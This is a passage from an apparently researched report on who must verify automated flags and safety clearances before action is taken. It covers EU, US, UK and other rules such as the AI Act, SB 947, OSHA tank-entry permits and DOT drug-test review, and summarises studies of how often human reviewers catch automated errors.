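Whether a safety camera is high-risk depends largely on its purpose. The employment entry in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes systems intended to make decisions affecting the terms of a work relationship or to "monitor and evaluate the performance and behaviour" of people in one. A camera that records breaches by named workers and feeds them into a points scheme fits that description well. A camera that sounds a siren when anyone enters a crane zone, without identifying them, probably doesn't, because it doesn't evaluate anyone's conduct.

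The Act exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task. But the exemption never covers a system that profiles people, and keeping a running record of a worker's breaches to assess their reliability looks very much like profiling. The refinery also cannot avoid the rules by buying a simple alarm and using it to discipline people. Under Article 25, a user who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the supplier's much heavier duties.

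Article 14(5) is the Act's only explicit requirement for prior verification. If a high-risk system identifies people remotely by their biometric data, such as their faces, the user may not act on the identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The Act allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. A refinery camera that picked the scaffolder's face out of a staff database would need the two-person check. The requirement would not cover a badge reader or a turnstile that only confirms a worker's claimed identity.

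The two people have to confirm who is in the picture, but not whether that person broke a rule. They could therefore identify the scaffolder correctly and still leave the mistake about the rest shelter uncorrected. Still, the requirement addresses a serious weakness of site cameras, which can attribute a real violation to the wrong worker.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027. This amending law entered into force in July 2026. For AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, the date is now 2 August 2028. Systems already in service when the rules start are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, so a camera system that a refinery installs in the next few months could remain exempt for years. Article 22 of the GDPR applies in the meantime.

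### Decisions that a labour platform must leave to a person

The EU's Platform Work Directive is more explicit than the AI Act about who must decide. It covers people who find work through digital labour platforms, including couriers, drivers and cleaners. Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) explains that a human being must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate someone's account or contract, and any other decision that is equally detrimental. Most of these protections also apply to the genuinely self-employed. The directive protects a courier whom an app suspends for riding without a helmet, but not a scaffolder hired in the ordinary way.

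Small financial penalties are a harder case. If a platform withholds payment for a delivery, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The law requires a human to make the decision only if it harms the worker as much as a restriction or suspension would. Withholding a week's earnings might do that much harm, but withholding payment for one delivery probably wouldn't.

The worker can also ask for an explanation and a review, and the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. If the decision breached the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks or, if that is impossible, pay compensation. Platforms must employ enough people with the competence and authority to override automated decisions, and may not dismiss them for doing so. This protection seems valuable because a reviewer who keeps cancelling penalties costs the platform money, and the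 platform could otherwise replace them with someone more agreeable.

The directive is also stricter on biometrics than the AI Act. Legal 500 reports that platforms may not identify a worker by comparing biometric data against a database of other people, no matter how many staff confirm the match. Platforms may still check a worker against that worker's own stored data where data protection law allows it.

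Few workers can rely on these rules so far. EU states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so by late November, and eight states, including Germany, had not published a draft. The Brussels Times reported that on the day of the deadline the European Commission urged governments to implement the directive "swiftly, fully and effectively". The Commission can take late governments to court, but that doesn't help the courier much, because a directive generally can't be enforced against a private company until national law implements it. A courier suspended in Germany would have to rely on the GDPR and existing German law.

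### California's SB 947

California's SB 947 comes closest of any law to describing the supervisor's job. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. It is narrower than the bill he vetoed in 2025.

The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), covers software that produces a simplified output, such as a score, classification or recommendation, to assist or replace human judgement in matters that materially affect people. A "no hard hat" flag is a classification, so a camera system used in disciplinary decisions would very likely be covered.

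Under section 1522 of the Labor Code, an employer may not rely solely on such a system for a disciplinary or termination decision. If the employer relies on it "primarily", a human must corroborate the decision. If the employer can't corroborate the output, or the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it to make the decision, so the review must come before the penalty.

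The reviewer may corroborate the decision using the data behind the output, or other material such as personnel files and witness interviews. An earlier draft would have required the reviewer to investigate independently and compile supporting information, according to a California Legislature analysis. Under the final text, a supervisor can rely solely on the clip that triggered the flag. Watching it should catch a grey hood mistaken for a bare head. It may not catch a false flag from the rest shelter if the clip shows only the scaffolder's head and shoulders, and the supervisor would have to check some other way whether the name is right.

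How much reliance counts as "primary" may matter a great deal, but the law doesn't define the term, according to an analysis in the National Law Review. An employer might argue that its supervisors decide for themselves and treat the flag as a tip. That argument is riskier under Section 1526.1, because once someone shows that the employer used an automated system for a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules on corroboration and notice. If a supervisor never records why they upheld a flag, the employer would have little proof.

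The worker must receive a separate written notice in plain language when the employer announces the decision. The notice must disclose that the employer relied primarily on an automated system and that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output, and it must include a contact for questions. The worker can then ask for a description of their own data that the system used. Earlier versions of the bill, summarised by CalMatters, would have gone further and given workers a copy of the last 12 months of the data. With only a description, the scaffolder might read an account of the video instead of seeing it.

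SB 947 does not mention fines or removal from a shift, and it doesn't define "disciplinary". The law probably covers deductions and penalty points imposed for breaking a safety rule, because these are disciplinary in the ordinary sense of the word. Other California laws may forbid the deductions anyway. Removal from a shift is less clear. Sending the scaffolder to fetch a hard hat and letting them return ten minutes later looks like a safety measure, but sending them home without pay for the rest of the day looks like a punishment. Employers will have an incentive to describe the punishment as a safety measure, and a court will have to look at what happened to the worker's pay and record.

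The law also excludes "identity and access management tools" from its definition. They are listed with spam filters and firewalls, which suggests that lawmakers had computer security in mind. A refinery might still try to apply the exclusion to a turnstile that rejects the scaffolder's badge after a third flag. That argument seems weak if the lockout is a penalty, because the exclusion would then exempt much of what the rule covers.

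The refinery might be liable even though the scaffolding firm pays the scaffolder's wages. SB 947 defines an employer as anyone who employs people or controls their wages, hours or working conditions, directly or through someone else. "Employ" includes permitting a person to work. A client that runs the cameras and decides who may stay on site could plausibly meet that definition. The law would not cover the refinery's charge to the scaffolding firm, because the charge is not discipline of an employee.

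The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can bring cases under the law. The civil penalty of $500 per violation looks modest for a large company, though a refinery that wrongly processed hundreds of flags could face hundreds of penalties. The law does not apply where a collective agreement explicitly waives it, sets out wages and working conditions, and provides protection from algorithmic management. National Law Review advises employers to identify which of their systems influence personnel decisions. On a construction site, that would include cameras bought only to sound an alarm, if supervisors have started using the clips to discipline people.

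The table covers the rules that require or encourage a human check. None of them requires a person to confirm an ordinary contractual charge from one company to another.

| Law | Decision covered | Check before or after effect | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| French Labour Code | Heavy sanctions, such as suspension or dismissal | Before: interview, then written reasons | In force |
| China, Administrative Penalty Law, Article 41 | State penalties based on electronic monitoring | Before: the authority reviews the record | July 2021 |
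| GDPR, Article 22 | Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person | Before, as a rule; afterwards under the contract and consent exceptions | May 2018 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | The same kind of decision | Usually after, on request; stricter for sensitive data | Enacted June 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14(5) | Action based on remote biometric identification | Before: two people confirm the identity | 2 December 2027 |
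| EU Platform Work Directive | Restriction, suspension, termination or equivalent harm | Before: a human decides; review afterwards on request | National laws due 2 December 2026 |
| California SB 947 | Discipline or termination that relies primarily on an automated system | Before: a human corroborates | 1 July 2027 |

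## Who may lawfully declare a worker fit or a hazardous job ready to start?

For the most dangerous jobs, the law usually specifies who must give the clearance. A foreman or crew chief signs for entry into a tank, a doctor decides what a truck driver's positive drug test means, and a licensed engineer releases an aircraft after maintenance. Most of these rules were written decades ago without AI in mind, but they largely determine what software may do today. Breath-alcohol testing is the main exception, because an instrument's reading is enough to take a driver off the road.

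### A permit to enter the tank

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) created a permit system for confined spaces with *Permit-Required Confined Spaces* (1993). The resulting standard, *§ 1910.146* (2018), covers general industry, which would include the crew cleaning the refinery's tank. OSHA has a similar standard for construction, and both require a supervisor's signature before entry.

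Workers need a permit to enter a tank if a person can get inside, the way in or out is restricted, the tank is not meant for continuous work, and it contains a serious hazard such as bad air. Entry begins as soon as any part of a worker's body crosses the opening, so a cleaner who leans in to look has entered.

The refinery must first isolate the tank, for example by bolting a solid plate across each pipe, or by closing two valves in a row and opening a drain between them. Someone then tests the air for oxygen, flammable gas and toxic gas, in that order, because many flammable-gas meters are unreliable when oxygen is low. The air counts as hazardous if oxygen is below 19.5% or above 23.5%, or if flammable gas exceeds a tenth of the lowest concentration that can burn. The cleaners may watch the tests and must get the results immediately. They can contest a clearance by demanding a new evaluation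 if they have reason to think the first was inadequate, but this protects them only if they suspect a problem before the air overcomes them.

The permit lists the test results, the testers' names or initials, the isolation measures, the rescue arrangements and the people allowed in. An entry supervisor, such as a foreman or crew chief, must sign it before anyone enters. An attendant stays outside, keeps count of the people in the tank and orders them out if conditions change. The supervisor cancels the permit when the job ends or a condition the permit doesn't allow arises in or near the tank. The employer keeps the cancelled permit for at least a year so that it can review any problems.

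OSHA's definition of the role makes the supervisor responsible for determining whether conditions are acceptable, but its list of duties lets them verify the tests and precautions "by checking that the appropriate entries have been made on the permit". Software can check those entries at least as well as a tired supervisor. The supervisor may also be one of the people entering the tank, which gives them a strong reason to make sure the air is safe but doesn't remove the pressure to get the job done.

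In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive's *Permit to Work Systems* tells assessors to consider whether a responsible person properly authorises the work and whether there is a formal procedure for handing equipment back to its operators. Under HSG250, the regulator's 2005 guide for the petroleum and chemical industries, one person issues the permit, the person in charge of the area agrees to it, and the person in charge of the job signs to accept its conditions. When the job is over, the person in charge of the job signs again, and an operator signs to take the equipment back.

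HSG250 warns that a permit does not by itself make a job safe. It also says that companies using electronic permits should prevent anyone from issuing one remotely without a site visit. OSHA's list of supervisor duties does not include a site visit, but a supervisor who had not visited the tank would struggle to show that they had determined its condition.

People with good intentions sometimes bypass permits. HSE cites an employee who knowingly ignored the permit system to help an operator. Nobody assessed the operator's breathing line, and the operator inhaled nitrogen instead of air.

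### The missing valve on Piper Alpha

The best-known failure of a permit system happened on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, where explosions and fire killed 167 people on 6 July 1988. Lord Cullen's public inquiry, which reported in 1990, concluded that the disaster probably began when operators restarted a pump without knowing that its safety valve was missing.

The platform had two pumps for condensate, a flammable liquid that separates from natural gas. The day shift had shut down pump A for maintenance. Under a separate permit, contractors had removed the pump's pressure safety valve for testing and covered the open pipe with a metal plate. They couldn't refit the valve before the shift ended, so their supervisor suspended the permit until the next day.

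That evening pump B stopped and would not restart. The night shift knew about the maintenance permit for pump A and that the main work hadn't begun, so returning pump A to service seemed reasonable. Nobody had told them that its valve was missing. Staff filed suspended permits in an office outside the control room, the two permits did not refer to each other, and the gap where the valve belonged could not be seen from the pump. When the operators started to bring pump A back, condensate leaked around the plate and ignited.

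Cullen found that people on the platform routinely departed from the written permit procedure. For example, contractors' supervisors often left permits on a desk at the end of a shift instead of returning them in person and explaining the state of the job.

Another signature on the restart would probably not have helped, because the signer would have had the same incomplete information as the operators. Software that linked every permit to the equipment it affected might have helped by refusing to release pump A while the valve permit was open, provided someone had recorded that the valve belonged to that pump. Piper Alpha is therefore a good argument for letting software block a clearance, but a much weaker one for letting it give clearance, because a program with only the maintenance permit on file would also have approved the restart.

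OSHA's confined-space standard requires that whenever one entry supervisor takes over from another, the supervisor determine that the work still matches the permit and that conditions are still acceptable.

### The doctor between the laboratory and the employer

Transport companies in the United States have used a form of prior verification since the late 1980s. The Department of Transportation requires drug tests for truck drivers, pilots and others in safety-sensitive jobs. A positive laboratory result is similar to a flag, and the employer may not act on it until a doctor, called the medical review officer, has verified it.

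eCFR's *Medical Review Officers and the Verification Process*, the online text of the federal rules, sets out the officer's qualifications. The officer must be a licensed physician with clinical experience of substance abuse disorders, pass an examination on the testing programme, and retrain and pass the examination again every five years. The officer may not profit from the employer's choice of laboratory.

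After a confirmed positive, the officer must speak to the worker in person or by telephone before telling the employer the result. If at least three attempts over 24 hours fail, the officer asks the employer's representative to have the worker call, without revealing why. The officer can verify the result without an interview if the worker declines to talk, doesn't call within 72 hours of getting the message, or can't be found within ten days.

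In the interview, the worker can offer a legitimate medical explanation, such as a prescription. The officer checks that the prescription is genuine and, if it explains the result, reports the test as negative. The worker normally has to prove the explanation and may get up to five more days to do it. For lower levels of codeine or morphine, the burden of proof is instead on the officer, who must report the test as negative unless he or she finds clinical evidence of unauthorised use.

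The interview can catch a mistake that better laboratory equipment would not. Laboratory staff may correctly find an amphetamine in the sample without knowing that the worker's doctor prescribed it. The refinery's false flag from the rest shelter is the same kind of mistake.

But the officer's power to correct mistakes is limited. The officer may not decide whether the employer picked the right person for a random test, and may settle a dispute about what happened when the worker gave the sample only if the paperwork reflects it. In one example from the rules, a laboratory swaps two workers' results, and the officer verifies both as reported and can correct them only when the laboratory admits the mistake. A worker who knows the result is wrong can ask for a test of the second half of the sample, but must do so within 72 hours of learning of that right.

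Negative results get a much lighter check. The officer's staff can review the paperwork, and the officer must personally review only 5% of the forms they handle each quarter, up to 500 negative results. Since a negative result helps to clear a driver for work, the rules require more scrutiny for penalising someone than for letting them drive. At the tank, the supervisor has to sign every clearance. The lighter check on negative drug tests makes some sense, because a doctor would learn little from interviewing the many people with clean samples, and few drug users would admit that the laboratory had missed something.

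Requiring a qualified person to review results has not always worked. *Procedures for Transportation Workplace Drug and Alcohol Testing Programs* (2000) describes one review officer who verified many positives without interviewing anyone. The tests had to be cancelled, and the employer had to put the workers back on duty. Another officer had counterfeit medical credentials. In a third case, a billing dispute between a laboratory and a company that managed tests for employers kept many results from reaching the employers for months. Some employers apparently assumed the missing results were negative and put workers into safety-sensitive jobs, including one who had tested positive. As on Piper Alpha, people gave a clearance because they had not received the information that should have stopped it.

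### Should the driver keep driving in the meantime?

Suppose a laboratory reports cocaine in a truck driver's sample on Monday, and the doctor who must verify the result can't reach the driver until Thursday. The Department of Transportation's *DOT Rule 49 CFR Part 40 Section 40.21* generally forbids the employer to "stand down" the driver, which means removing them from safety-sensitive work because of a result the doctor has not yet verified. In most cases the employer won't even know about the result.

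This seems an odd choice for a safety regulator, and opinion was fairly evenly divided when the department reconsidered it before revising the rules in 2000. Supporters of standing drivers down argued that safety matters more than confidentiality, and that doctors overturned few laboratory positives. They also said no company should have to let someone fly a plane when it knew that person had tested positive.

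Opponents replied that the practice treated workers as guilty until proved innocent and made the doctor's review pointless. They said colleagues would guess why a driver had disappeared from the schedule, and a later negative result would not repair the driver's reputation. They added that a positive drug test doesn't show that someone is impaired. The Department of Transportation knew of no drug-related accident that had happened while a driver was waiting for verification. This is weak evidence of safety, because few drivers are waiting at any one time and most wait only briefly, so you would expect few accidents even if the risk were real.

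The department kept the ban but allowed employers to apply for a waiver. It had obtained a similar waiver for its own staff, including some air traffic controllers. An employer with a waiver must keep paying the worker and hide the reason for the absence from colleagues. The absence may last no more than five days unless the doctor asks for longer in writing. If the doctor reports a negative, the worker returns immediately and the employer may keep no record that identifies the worker as having tested positive. An applicant must also supply two years of data on how many laboratory positives its review officers upheld, so that the department can judge the precision of the flags before anyone acts on them early.

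These conditions would suit a building site quite well. A refinery could keep the scaffolder off high work while a supervisor reviewed the clip. If the flag was false, the refinery could pay for the lost time and delete the entry.

The ban applies only to action based on the unverified result. *DOT Rule 49 CFR Part 40 Section 40.21 Q&A* (2001) explains that an employer may have a policy of removing drivers immediately after an accident or on reasonable suspicion of drug use, if other rules and labour agreements allow it. The employer may not remove someone only because they are waiting for a random test result, since nothing has happened to justify removal.

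### When an instrument's reading is enough

Alcohol tests have no equivalent of the doctor's interview. Under *DOT Rule 49 CFR Part 40 Section 40.247*, a driver whose screening test shows a concentration of 0.02 or higher must take a confirmation test. Concentration is measured in grams of alcohol per 210 litres of breath, according to eCFR. A technician runs the confirmation test on a device that prints the result. The Department of Transportation requires the technician to send any result of 0.02 or higher directly to the employer immediately.

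*DOT Rule 49 CFR Part 40 Section 40.23* requires the employer to immediately remove a driver whose alcohol concentration is 0.04 or above. The driver can't return to safety-sensitive work without completing a formal return-to-duty process. Between 0.02 and 0.039, the employer must remove the driver temporarily. FMCSA, the agency that regulates trucks and buses, confirms that the alcohol rule does not require a medical review officer.

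Treating alcohol differently makes sense. A prescription can make a drug lawful, but the alcohol limit applies whatever the source, so a doctor would have little to ask about. A breath test also measures how much alcohol is in the driver's body at the time, whereas a urine test may detect a drug taken days earlier. Alcohol measured on Monday would be gone by the time a doctor called on Thursday.

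The technician must wait at least 15 minutes before the confirmation test, so that alcohol left in the mouth can disperse, and must cancel an invalid test. But the technician can't use personal judgment to clear a driver who tests at 0.05. The confirmed reading in effect determines the outcome, because the rule depends only on that number.

A missing hard hat rarely meets that standard, because whether it is a violation depends on the zone, the task and who the person was. The gas reading at the tank meets it only as a reason to refuse entry. An oxygen level of 17% is enough to keep the crew out, but a normal level of 20.9% does not by itself justify letting them in.

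### Nuclear plants, aircraft and remote medical checks

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's fitness-for-duty rules, 10 CFR Part 26, also have a medical review officer interview workers about positive drug tests, but they allow plants to act earlier. Some plants run the initial test themselves before sending the sample to an outside laboratory. If that test is positive for marijuana or cocaine, the plant may suspend the worker's access before the laboratory confirms the result, but only if the laboratory confirmed at least 85% of the plant's initial positives for that drug over the previous six-month reporting period.

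This is an explicit precision threshold for acting on a flag, and I know of nothing like it for site cameras.

However, it measures only agreement with the laboratory, so a flag still counts as correct if the doctor later accepts the worker's prescription. The suspended worker keeps full pay, and the plant must clear the worker's record if the laboratory result is negative.

The alcohol limit for nuclear workers falls with time at work, from 0.04 to 0.03 after one hour and 0.02 after two, because a worker with a low reading later in the shift would have had a higher one at the start. When a worker's behaviour raises doubts about their fitness, a qualified professional must assess them face to face. A presidential order of May 2025 told the commission to revise its regulations wholesale, so these details may change.

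Aviation relies on licensed people throughout. Under EU rules, an aircraft can't normally fly after maintenance until certifying staff have issued a certificate of release to service. These engineers need a licence, the maintenance company's authorisation and at least six months of relevant maintenance work in the previous two years. The signer certifies that the company has done the ordered work properly and that there are no known faults that endanger the flight. After a major overhaul, one engineer may sign for the whole aircraft based on other engineers' signatures for their parts of the work. Like the entry supervisor at the tank, this engineer relies heavily on records, but qualified people have inspected the work those records describe.

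In Russia, a government decree that took effect in September 2023 allows employers to carry out pre-shift medical examinations remotely. A bus driver, for example, might sit at a terminal that measures blood pressure, pulse, temperature and breath alcohol while a camera records the examination. The terminal sends the data to a medical worker, who can be in another city. The medical worker, rather than the terminal, decides whether the driver is fit and signs the conclusion electronically.

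### Could software sign?

OSHA's construction rules define a "competent person" as someone who can identify existing and predictable hazards and is authorised to correct them promptly. British regulations refer to sufficient training and experience or knowledge, and "other qualities". Software can already identify some hazards, and an employer could give it control of a lock or an alarm. It is much harder to argue that a program is a person with training and experience, or that it can predict a hazard nobody has entered in its records.

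As of October 2026, OSHA had no regulations specific to AI in safety programmes. A legal commentary in National Law Review concludes that AI does not replace competent or qualified persons, and advises that people should make the final decision to stop or restart work. This is lawyers' advice, not an OSHA ruling. For the tank, however, the rule almost certainly requires a human entry supervisor, because the permit must identify the supervisor as an "individual, by name".

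The table shows how far software could probably go under each set of rules.

| Decision | Who must make it | What software could do |
|---|---|---|
| Tank entry, US | The named entry supervisor | Check the entries and hold an incomplete permit, but not sign |
| Permit to work, Britain | An authorised person, under HSG250 | The same; no statute expressly bans a software signature, but an employer would find one hard to defend |
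| Positive drug test, US transport | A physician | Deliver results and match paperwork, but not interview or verify |
| Negative drug test, US transport | A physician, with help from supervised staff | Probably match the paperwork, with the physician still responsible |
| Confirmed breath-alcohol result | Nobody has discretion; the employer must act on the number | Send the result and lock the driver out of the vehicle |
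| Fitness for duty, US nuclear | A physician or other qualified professional | Suspend access under strict conditions, but not find someone fit |
| Aircraft release, EU | Licensed and authorised certifying staff | Check the records, but not issue the certificate |
| Remote medical examination, Russia | A medical worker | Take and send the measurements, but not sign |

Employers have more freedom to let software refuse a clearance than to let it grant one. A refinery can add an automatic lock to the tank without breaking OSHA's rule, as long as a supervisor still signs before anyone enters. The clearest exception is the stand-down ban, under which a trucking company may not program its scheduling system to remove a driver while a doctor is still reviewing the driver's positive test.

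### Who answers for a wrong clearance

If the crew enters bad air, OSHA will look first at the employers. National Law Review points out that an employer can't hand off its safety duties to a vendor or an algorithm. More than one employer may be responsible at the refinery. OSHA requires the refinery to tell the cleaning contractor about the tank's hazards and the precautions the refinery has taken. It also requires the contractor to obtain that information and coordinate the entry. If the refinery's software wrongly reports that a valve is shut and the contractor's supervisor signs, both companies will have to explain what they checked. Either company might sue the software supplier, but it would still have its own safety duties.

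The person who signed may also face penalties. In Britain, prosecutors can charge an employee who fails to take reasonable care for others' safety, which could include someone who issues a permit without checking the isolation. American workplace safety law mainly penalises employers, who can face up to six months in prison if their wilful violation kills a worker. An aircraft engineer can lose their licence. The Department of Transportation can tell employers to stop using a review officer who seriously breaks its rules.

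Such a penalty would have no effect on a program, which is one reason to want a human signature. But for the same reason, employers may be tempted to keep a foreman on the permit mainly to take the blame. A foreman who signs forty software-prepared permits a shift is responsible for all of them but may have time to visit only two or three of the sites.

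## How well do people catch an automated system's errors?

In studies, people have rejected or corrected anywhere from a fifth to three-quarters of an automated system's wrong outputs. They are also less likely to find a problem themselves when software that usually reports such problems has missed it. There seems to be no published experiment in which safety officers reviewed camera flags or permits, so most of the evidence comes from doctors, pilots and students.

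### False alarms and missing alarms

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was reliable but not perfect. When the aid missed an event, the students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the instruments. Many also followed wrong instructions from the aid even though the instruments contradicted it. The researchers concluded that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information (quoted in *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease medicine).

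*Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, uses Mosier's terms for these failures. A commission error means following wrong advice, and an omission error means missing a problem because the system did not detect it. A supervisor who approves the scaffolder's fine for taking off a hard hat in the rest shelter makes a commission error. If someone has shut the wrong valve and the entry supervisor signs for the tank because the software showed no warning, the supervisor makes an omission error.

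People are also bad at finding things that rarely occur. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images resembling X-rayed luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

### Accepting a wrong output

For fines, the main question is how often a reviewer rejects a false flag. The most worrying figures come from a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The experimenters made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms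 correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* tested more directly whether people catch false flags. In the experiment, 120 medical students prescribed drugs in nine simulated cases, and the software sometimes warned of an error that wasn't there. The students accepted more than half of these false alerts.

Outside medicine, *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online crowdworkers on decisions about teaching, and *Transparent systems, opaque results* tested an aid that recommended which way to manoeuvre. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of ordinary clinical work in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, in a quarter of cases.

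In *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias* (2023), Wang, Ding and colleagues asked 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals to check 200 MRI scans for a torn knee ligament. Each clinician read every scan twice, once with AI and once without, at least 14 days apart.

| Study | Who checked | The system's error | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
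| Dratsch and colleagues | Radiologists | Wrong mammogram rating | 20% (inexperienced) to 46% (very experienced) |
| *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* | Medical students | False alert | 34% to 48%, depending on the type of case |
| *AI Knows Best?* | Tutors and crowdworkers | Wrong label | 34% for tutors, about 25% for crowdworkers |
| *Transparent systems, opaque results* | Users of a manoeuvring aid | Worse manoeuvre recommended | 43% |
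| Wang and colleagues | Clinicians | Wrong knee diagnosis | 67% |
| Study cited in *Black Box Warning* | Clinicians at work | False atrial fibrillation diagnosis | About 75% |

These percentages measure slightly different things on tasks of differing difficulty, so the table doesn't show that knee doctors are more careful than radiologists. A low figure can also mean that the cases were hard, so to tell how much harm the advice did, you need to know how the same people would have done without it.

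In the knee study, the clinicians' accuracy rose from 87.2% alone to 96.4% with AI, while the software by itself was right on about 91% of the readings. With AI, the clinicians' accuracy rose from 88% to 99% on the scans the software got right, but fell from 77% to 67% on those it got wrong. Their overall accuracy improved because the software was usually right. Two of the study's authors worked for a company that makes medical AI, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

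The study's best-known figure is that automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors that clinicians made with AI. Of the 290 errors in the AI-assisted round, 132 were cases in which the clinician had been right without the software and then agreed with its wrong diagnosis. The figure is therefore a share of the errors, not the share of wrong advice that clinicians accepted. The count of 132 is probably too high, because people give different answers on different days and some of these errors would probably have happened without the AI. Clinicians also changed from a wrong answer alone to a right one despite wrong advice, about half as often.

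In interviews afterwards, all the clinicians denied that the AI had misled them. A refinery therefore can't find out by asking its supervisors whether they are approving false flags.

### Rejecting advice without catching errors

A reviewer can also reject a lot of a system's advice and still miss its errors. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest relevant experiment, run by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who each saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or played a lending game, so the researchers could measure the results of each choice, and they paid the professionals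 more for choosing well.

About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The rest used a "generic" model that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate. The models were about 85% to 92% accurate in the researchers' own tests, which had no separate data to confirm the figures.

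The professionals followed the two models equally often, so the warning did not make them noticeably more selective. Even when a model graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Most of them would have earned more by always taking the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The generic model nevertheless shifted their choices against women and Italians, and EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's summary, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

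The professionals' own preferences also affected their decisions, with or without AI. Italians tended to prefer Italian applicants, and Germans preferred German ones. On a site, a supervisor might cancel doubtful flags against their own crew and uphold similar ones against a contractor's crew. The supervisor's rejection rate would look healthy, but the fines would be less fair than before.

Undue rejection also occurs in medicine. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a study in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance because the radiologists gave them too little weight.

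A more useful measure of a reviewer is whether they accept correct outputs more often than wrong ones. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a study of decision support in industrial tasks, lists this among several ways researchers define excessive reliance. Users of the manoeuvring aid followed it in 75.3% of trials when it was right and 56.6% when it was wrong, so they had some ability to tell the difference but still followed wrong advice more than half the time.

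### Missing what the system did not report

A supervisor reviewing a fine at least has a specific claim to check. At the tank, the dangerous output may be a screen with every item green, and the supervisor has to notice a problem that the screen doesn't show.

In the prescribing experiment, software that correctly warned of prescribing errors reduced the number that students missed by 38% to 47%, depending on the type of case. When the software failed, students missed 25% to 33% more errors than they did without it. Permit software that usually catches a missing isolation could therefore make an entry supervisor more likely to miss one when the software does, because the supervisor has stopped looking.

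Experienced professionals can also follow a poor automated recommendation. In *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), pilots chose where to divert a flight. In one scenario, the AI recommended Hanover, which the company also preferred, but the airport was running out of capacity. Six of eight pilots who received the recommendation chose Hanover without considering the traffic there, compared with one of eight who had no AI support. With two other versions of the AI support, four of eight and three of eight did so.

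The researchers estimate that a recommendation made the mistake six times as likely, but the groups were so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.92 to 39, so the true effect could be small or very large. Still, the scenario resembles tank entry more closely than any of the medical studies do, because the pilots had to find out about a condition elsewhere that the recommendation didn't take into account. For the crew at the tank, that condition might be a nearby job that has overrun.

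### Are a person and an AI better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested whether adding a person to a system makes it more accurate, by pooling 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured the differences between groups in standard deviations (Hedges' g) so that results from different tasks could be compared. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

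The average combines two very different results. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One experiment in the analysis used the same set-up for several tasks. People classified birds with 81% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 90%. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI.

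Later work has still found the gap. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the 2024 analysis for generative AI with 1,955 results from 420 papers. People and AI together again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two (g = −0.35). *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on overseeing AI, had pointed out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022–23, which might have suggested that newer systems were easier to work with.

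The second figure is based on only 171 results, because few experiments also tested the AI alone. AI agents did most of the searching and data extraction, and the authors checked only 30 papers at each stage. The new analysis excludes simple classifiers and rule-based aids, so it is more relevant to a vision-language model that explains a flag than to permit software that compares dates. The 2024 analysis may describe that software better.

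The newer analysis found that results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this is a correlation and the experiments may have differed in other ways. Only three experiments in the 2024 collection had assigned separate parts in advance. At the refinery, the software could check every certificate's expiry date while the supervisor checks the valves, instead of both checking whether the permit is in order.

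I don't think the negative average is a strong argument against prior verification, because these experiments mostly count all kinds of error together. A supervisor who can only approve or reject proposed fines may cancel valid ones, which lowers accuracy, but can't create a new wrongful fine. Similarly, if the software's refusal is final, a second signature at the tank can't turn it into a clearance. The second signature can still do harm if the first person checks less carefully because somebody else will sign.

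### What raises or lowers the catch rate

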